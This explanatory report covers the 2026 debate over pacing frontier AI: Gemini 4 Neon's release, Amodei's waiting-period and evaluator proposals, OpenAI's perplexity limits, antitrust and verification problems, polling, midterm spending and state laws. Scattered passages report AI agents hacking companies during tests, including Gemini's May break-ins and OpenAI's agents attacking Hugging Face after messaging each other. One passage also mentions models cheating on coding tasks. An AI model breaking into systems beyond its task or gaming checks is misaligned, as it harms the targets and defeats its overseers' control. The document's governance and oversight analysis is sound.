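Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. It replaced a model that was only seven weeks old. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third overall. Google's own comparison, reproduced in Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. Armstrong and colleagues would expect leads that small to produce the most dangerous kind of race.

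Google released Neon before Anthropic announced its delay, so it wasn't taking advantage of the delay. The release does show that Google hadn't visibly slowed down in the two months since Demis Hassabis agreed that the industry should, but it doesn't prove that Google's safeguards are weak. Google sells Neon as a mid-range model, below its larger Carbon, and reserved the version built for cybersecurity work for trusted defenders, according to Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched*. But four models in seven weeks can't have left outsiders much time to examine each one.

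Google's record on disclosure is more troubling. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. Google revealed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted similar incidents in July. A company facing close competition has a motive to stay quiet about its accidents, although embarrassment would also explain the delay.

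In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate its pace with other labs, but that some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). That week, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported on the company's appeals for restraint in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Such appeals make most sense from a lab in one of the two lower zones of the game, because a lab that thought L was above 833 would slow down without asking anyone.

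### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can improve safeguards as well as weaken them, if companies compete to look responsible. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and other labs can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

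In the game, a good reputation adds a reward for being careful. With L at 100, a lab facing a careful rival gains 15.6 by skipping safety work, so a reward of 16 would keep both labs careful if they already were. A lab facing a careless rival gains 26.4 by being careless too, so it would need a reward of 27, more than a quarter of the prize, to become careful first. If these figures are roughly right, a race to the top is easier to sustain than to start.

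Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because Amodei feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race Anthropic had hoped to avoid began anyway. Amodei has since told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

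Anthropic's written policies had more influence. It published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, hoping to pressure its competitors, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar ones. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give evaluators employee-like access, and by November OpenAI had signed up four independent assessors. Amodei's account is plausible in both cases, but the July attack gave OpenAI its own reasons to want outside assessors. A policy document is also easier to copy than a six-week delay, because a company that delays has to give something up.

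This kind of influence could also weaken safeguards. If labs adopt good practices because people compare them with Anthropic, they may feel less pressure to keep a promise that Anthropic has dropped. Amodei also acknowledges that a lab has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic can therefore justify almost any improvement to its models as a way to gain influence over safety, which makes the theory hard to test while the company is ahead.

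The delay to Anthropic's next model is a better test because it reduces the company's lead. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. By then its rivals will have had at least six weeks to gain on it, so an extension would be harder to explain to shareholders than the original delay.

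## Should development be slowed, and could it be?

A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so most plans for slowing AI would bind all the leading labs at once. Supporters of these plans disagree about what to limit and who should set the limit.

### The plans

The October 2025 statement that Max Tegmark promoted would bar only the development of superintelligence, until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Labs could still improve models short of superintelligence as fast as they liked.

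Two months after the letter asking for a pause, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of capping how much AI capability could grow each year. It also described an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, that would check the largest projects, but no such authority exists. Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that in November 2025 the company was still only recommending research to help decide whether to slow down.

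The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They left open whether anyone should use those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The signatories' published comments show how little they agreed on. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

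Amodei's September essay was more specific. He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

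In November, Anthropic's CEO outlined legislation for companies at or near the AI frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by more than six weeks; CEO proposes five principles for regulation") describes the outline's five principles.

| Principle | What would happen under the law |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Labs assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents. |
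| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed outsiders test the models. Officials can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable. |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent assessors get access close to an employee's. |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A lab waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators can extend the wait. |
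| Pacing | Officials can block training or deployment when a model's safeguards have not kept up with its abilities. |

States could set stricter rules than federal ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief proposes limits on model training") adds that Amodei wants legislation because even one company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public.

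### How a waiting period would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him as saying it would stop the automation loop "from accelerating out of control".

With a 90-day wait, a model has to be at least 90 days old before it can help improve a successor, so a chain in which each model helps build the next could have at most four links a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself would allow 26. Labs could still train additional models with the help of older ones, and any one link could be a large step. But a new model could not immediately start improving its successor, and people would have time to study it first.

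How much a wait hinders a lab depends on how often the lab produces a better model. If it does so every three months, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers without their best model's help for about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. Anthropic's experiment therefore hinders a lab much less than the law Amodei proposes would.

Regulators would have to decide which models count. If the rule covered only large gains in capability, a lab could improve its model in many small steps and never have to wait. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research from its 14-day wait. This is sensible because safety staff need the new model most, but some safety research also makes models more capable. For instance, a better way to catch a model cheating on coding tasks also helps a lab train a model that codes better.

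### OpenAI's limits and the yardstick

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want labs to agree on how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safeguards grew and as people became more capable. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

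OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads N tokens and gives each correct next token a probability p. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better. The table converts published scores on OpenAI's test into the average probability of the correct token, using a geometric mean and assuming natural logarithms.

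| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

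The gains in perplexity look small, but they came with large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki proposes that labs promise not to go below an agreed perplexity score until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He prefers perplexity to measures of how much research AI does because it would reflect a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining, whether people or machines made them. He thinks such a run is conceivable as early as 2027.

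Labs are difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one lab's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, the first model's loss per token is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00, which is worse than GPT-3.5. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and got permission to use the same test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI group, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would remove this distortion. But labs would also need a common test, and OpenAI reported its scores on its own internal code, which it can hardly share with every competitor.

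Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and reasoning methods had improved greatly in between. A lab that reached an agreed limit could stop pretraining and keep improving the model with reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements as well.

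PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has proposed no first limit or date, so OpenAI has so far offered only a way to describe a limit. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

### The case for leaving it to the labs

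Mark Zuckerberg thinks the market already rewards caution. He expects trust and alignment to become what most distinguishes one AI agent from another, so labs that neglect them will lose customers. Mint quotes him as saying that labs also risk "significant liability if their models cause harm". Jensen Huang agrees that market forces make new laws unnecessary. Amodei would also keep companies liable, even if they followed the new rules. But unlike Zuckerberg, he thinks some accidents would be too large for any company to pay for.

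David Sacks argues that labs that don't want to build superintelligence can agree not to, without government, and that making regulation a condition of restraint will look like "blackmail of the public". Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Senator John Cornyn likewise said developers were free to slow down, but added that their competitors wouldn't. The labs answer Sacks by pointing to those competitors. A lab can stop by itself, as several did in 2026, but it can't stop the others, and an agreement among them might be illegal.

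Satya Nadella takes a position between the two. He supports independent auditors and wants mechanisms that make pacing "more than just talk", but he also wants AI's benefits to spread broadly across countries, communities and companies, without a handful of organisations in control. An insurer could keep building today's models into its claims department while labs took longer to develop the next ones. Nadella's concern about control is harder to address, because the few companies that build frontier models are also the best able to design limits on them.

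### Who would gain?

Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also complained that Amodei said a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. These critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they govern.

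Anthropic had tried to answer part of this charge in June. Its proposed rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would be exempt, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would probably cross those thresholds long before it succeeded, so the rules might still protect the leaders from their most serious challengers.

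The charge is more convincing for some of Amodei's principles than for others. Mandatory risk assessments and embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic little extra, because it has already adopted them, while rivals would have to catch up. Dave Karpf wants more government action, but he argues that Amodei asks only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Karpf agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

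A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would hold back the leading lab most, while a lab six months behind could keep using its best model without interruption. A limit on perplexity would also restrict the leader first, but if every lab reached the limit, the leader might keep whatever advantage it had in customers and money.

Anthropic's conduct around its stock listing is evidence for both views. The company told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz reports. Someone who suspects pacing was a slogan could quote that sentence. But soon after trading began, the company announced that it had delayed its next model. That delay does not answer Karpf's remark that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

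People who are more afraid of AI than Amodei accuse Anthropic of being too competitive to make pacing work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race, and that its example isn't good enough to justify this.

A company's motives are a reason to examine its proposal closely, but they don't show whether the rule would work. Insurers support fire regulations because fires cost them money, and the regulations still make people safer. The AI companies have at least made their case in public, where rivals and critics can look for clauses that favour the company proposing them.

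### Would China win?

President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. The gap is narrow enough to make this a serious objection to slowing down. Amodei wrote in the November essay that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. If China kept going at full speed, a six-week American delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September would use up all of it.

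Amodei wants to slow China's AI development as well. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres abroad, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. If these controls worked, American labs would have more time to be careful without losing their lead.

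*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced research to steal. If half of China's progress depended on these sources, a year's delay in America would delay China by about six months, so the American lead would shrink by six months instead of twelve. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share. The argument is also in tension with Amodei's plan, because the better America gets at preventing theft and distillation, the less its own delays will slow China.

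The controls make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The description is hostile, but Amodei does openly want to keep China behind.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* separates the two policies in his September essay. One would throttle Chinese AI with export controls and better security. The other is a deal that would ban uses such as designing biological weapons, require testing before release and limit the speed of self-improvement. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests a way to combine them, in which America relaxes some controls if China accepts limits. This would give China a reason to agree. But America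 would lose some protection if China later cheated, so the deal's value depends heavily on whether anyone could detect cheating.

### What delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view slowing development could also delay those cures. The guests on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* considered how far an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

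The two sides are arguing about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how much a delay would lower that chance. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, about a sixth of all deaths. An eighteen-month delay would then mean 15 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, and about a fifth for someone who puts it at 1%. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the delay even if it removed the risk completely.

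The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour caution, and the risk that delay lets a less careful developer get ahead. It also probably exaggerates the loss, because slowing frontier development would leave existing models available to medical researchers, and drug trials take years no matter how capable the model that found the drug. Delay also leaves more room to correct a mistake. Labs can speed up again if the fears prove unfounded, although the world will have lost time and the lives that earlier cures would have saved. After a rapid build-up, there may be no chance to try again if the fears prove justified.

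Supporters of fast development can still object that "some time" might turn into decades, because officials who stop something dangerous are rarely blamed for the cures it might have produced. A limit that expired unless lawmakers renewed it would partly address this objection.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as a restriction of output, like an agreement between oil companies to pump less.

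If AI firms agreed to slow development and were challenged under antitrust law, the outcome would depend largely on which of two tests the court used. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, are automatically illegal, and a court that put a slowdown agreement in this group probably wouldn't consider any safety argument. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

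Labs would face much less antitrust risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable than if they jointly promised to slow down. A 1984 law on cooperative research gives joint projects some protection, but Holland & Knight doubts that it goes far enough to cover agreements on pacing. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let labs discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

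A broad waiver of competition law would be risky, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing what to charge for them. But much of what Amodei wants doesn't need a waiver. A lab can let in evaluators on its own, and labs that obey a 90-day waiting period required by law have not made an agreement with one another. Competition law is mainly an obstacle to private pacts, which are the quickest route while Congress has yet to act.

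### Who would check?

Embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab follows its own rules, Amodei writes in a passage quoted by The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator with an employee's access could check the records to see whether researchers had used a new model during its 14-day wait, or whether the lab had ignored an alarm. Before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator might have asked why OpenAI let a test continue after its agents began exchanging messages. But even an evaluator who can read every file can't show that a model has no hidden faults, because the lab's own researchers can't.

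Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Karpf replies that supervisors can do their job only because the law puts them there and lets the government impose heavy fines. A lab that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Both OpenAI and Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from METR's reports in 2026, and OpenAI decided which questions METR could investigate.

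Money also threatens evaluators' independence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the lab's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, but if the lab pays them as well as its own staff, they depend on it. Karpf compares this arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's accounting fraud. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That would fund a lot of checking, but it also gives Accenture a strong reason to avoid losing a client worth $200 million a year.

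The venture capitalist Bill Gurley opposes using evaluators whom the labs already know. That would exclude many qualified people, because the field is small. It might be better for the government to charge every frontier lab a fee and assign the evaluators itself, so that no lab could choose or dismiss its own. The ChinaTalk guests discussed something like jury duty for AI researchers.

Evaluators' powers matter as much as who pays them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would examine every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release its model anyway, so the requirement would work only if the centre had enough staff. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier labs, government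 assessment could be quicker and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

### Why this is harder than counting missiles

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles although neither trusted the other. Satellites could photograph silos, and later treaties let inspectors visit bases and count the missiles. Missiles are large and take time to build, and their numbers are easy to compare.

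The pace of AI improvement has no standard unit. Nathan Lambert, one of the ChinaTalk guests, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could say only that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. If a treaty had capped that factor at 1.5, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic was complying or going up to twice as fast as permitted.

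Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, as OpenAI suggested in 2023. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large, hot and use a lot of power. But METR found that Anthropic had sped up even though the computing it used for training had not grown any faster, so counting training chips would not have revealed the change. A better algorithm can be a few pages of code, and an agent working on one looks, from outside, much like an agent processing insurance claims.

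A waiting period is easier to verify than a rate of progress, because inspectors only have to establish whether the lab used the model to improve the next one during the 90 days. They would still need access to the lab's internal records and some assurance that no copy of the model was in use elsewhere. American law could require American labs to provide both. Under an agreement with China, the two countries would have to admit each other's inspectors or find a neutral body they both trusted. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of a public report, and it would presumably be even less willing to show that evidence to Chinese inspectors.

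## How has the dispute shaped public opinion and law?

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The hacking incidents and resignations of 2026 hardly changed how many people were worried, but far more people began to want politicians to act that year. By December, American law mostly required labs to publish what they were doing, and very little of it let officials stop them.

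### Opinion before and after the summer

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. It published the results in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
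| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, as people were getting to know ChatGPT, and has stayed at about half since. Pew Research Center finished its latest survey, of 3,488 adults, on 28 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain why a majority was worried. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has risen among people under 30. In June, 55% of them were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group, although they use AI more than older adults do.

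Several other poll questions allow a comparison of opinion before and after the July attack. On the pace of AI, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October and included 3,526 registered voters. The last two rows of the table come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

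| View | Before the attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (September) |
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (voters) | About the same as later (August 2025) | 62% (October) |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October) |

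The first comparison is rough, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did, but the first two rows don't suggest that the attack frightened many people who had been calm before. The change is in the last row. Navigator's figure was 11% in August and 16% in September, so most of the rise came in the weeks when Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay and candidates were campaigning against data centres. The poll can't separate these causes. Even in October, three times as many people chose inflation and the cost of living.

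Opinion shifted more in Gallup's survey with Bentley University than in Pew's. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes grew less positive after two years of improvement, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly 40% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31%. The two surveys' trends are compatible, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can later decide that the harm outweighs the good.

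### What people want, and what they fear

Support for slowing AI depends on the alternative a poll offers. In September, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about slowing AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, with the rest unsure or not answering. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters preferred to slow down and 8% to speed up, but the poll came from a think tank that favours caution. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development.

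CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down, and the survey did not make them choose between the two. Very few wanted to stop it altogether. Politicians on either side could cite the poll accurately. The public seems to want roughly what Amodei wants, including going slower while staying ahead, which is the part of his position that critics find hardest to reconcile.

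Fear of extinction also varies with the wording of the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters thought AI *could* get out of control and endanger humanity. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 2,545 adults rated the size of several risks, and a far smaller share rated the risk of extinction as high (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

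| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Researchers in AI Impacts' survey likewise worried more about ordinary harms than about AI escaping human control. Experts and the public differ over jobs. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. By June 2026 the public's figure had risen to 71%.

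Experts were also far more hopeful overall in the same 2024 surveys, with 56% expecting AI to be good for the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. (In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* also put the public figure at 17%, but over ten years.) The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey were evenly split between wanting faster and slower progress, while the public leans heavily towards slower, so a lab head who asks for restraint has more support among voters than among researchers.

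Worries about children and misinformation are harder to measure because pollsters tend to group them together. Navigator's category "the impact on society" combined fake content, dependence on AI and students who fail to develop skills, and 35% put it among their top two concerns. Another category, which 44% chose, combined scams, cyberattacks, weapons and threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many were thinking of extinction and how many of a fraudulent phone call. Individuals also combine different fears. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver in Minnesota says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving lorries, then brings up *The Terminator*.

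Polls show little public trust in the government or companies to manage AI. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about 60% lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party on AI. When Navigator let people choose up to three possible regulators, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and industry, which is encouraging for supporters of embedded evaluators. Even after the events of the summer, 21% chose AI companies.

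### Campaign money

Both sides tried to win votes in Congress, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of building a large fund to reward friendly politicians and frighten the others. On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight.

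The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which drew on Federal Election Commission records, identifies the main donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
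| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These totals are approximate. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. The network also includes a non-profit that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, so campaign-finance records show only part of the money.

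Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, while Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory cost the group future donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

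By autumn both networks had mostly withdrawn from the races voters were watching. An Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In a late exception, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

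Candidates didn't always agree with the groups that spent money on them, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". But a bill has to pass both chambers and get past the president, so a group that wants Congress to do nothing needs few allies there, while Public First has to win at every stage.

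### Lobbying and a leaked bill

The labs' requests to government have changed a lot. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI wanted binding rules again. These changes partly reflect the evidence, since the company had a much worse summer in 2026 than in 2025, but they also match the political mood in Washington fairly closely.

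Anthropic has asked for regulation more consistently, but its lobbying caused trouble in October 2026, when a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise the draft to address pre-emption, the question of whether federal rules would override state laws. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz).

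Critics saw the leaked draft as evidence of regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public. That is true of Amodei's essays but less true of the draft, which became public only through a leak. The company promised changes only afterwards.

The campaign groups also disagree mainly about pre-emption, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Companies that want one national standard have a fair point, since following 50 different laws is expensive, especially for small firms. But a national standard weaker than California's would override California's law without fully replacing it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order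 telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can delay or discourage state laws but can't abolish them.

### What the states passed

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so it would not cover a small model making dangerous decisions.

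A year later he signed SB 53, also sponsored by Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported it. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace much of it with requirements close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois went further with a law on audits.

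Supporters of regulation therefore won on disclosure but not on control. The companies gave up little, because the large labs already published safety frameworks. But the laws made this voluntary practice mandatory, and a lab that drops a published commitment must now do so where a state official can see it. The incident reports may prove more useful, given how long Google took to mention its model's May break-ins.

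### Control without a statute

The strongest restraint on any American lab in 2026 came from an administration that opposes regulation. A government directive made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After that, the White House asked OpenAI in June to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and the company released it in stages, Axios reports. When Mythos returned for some customers, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government.

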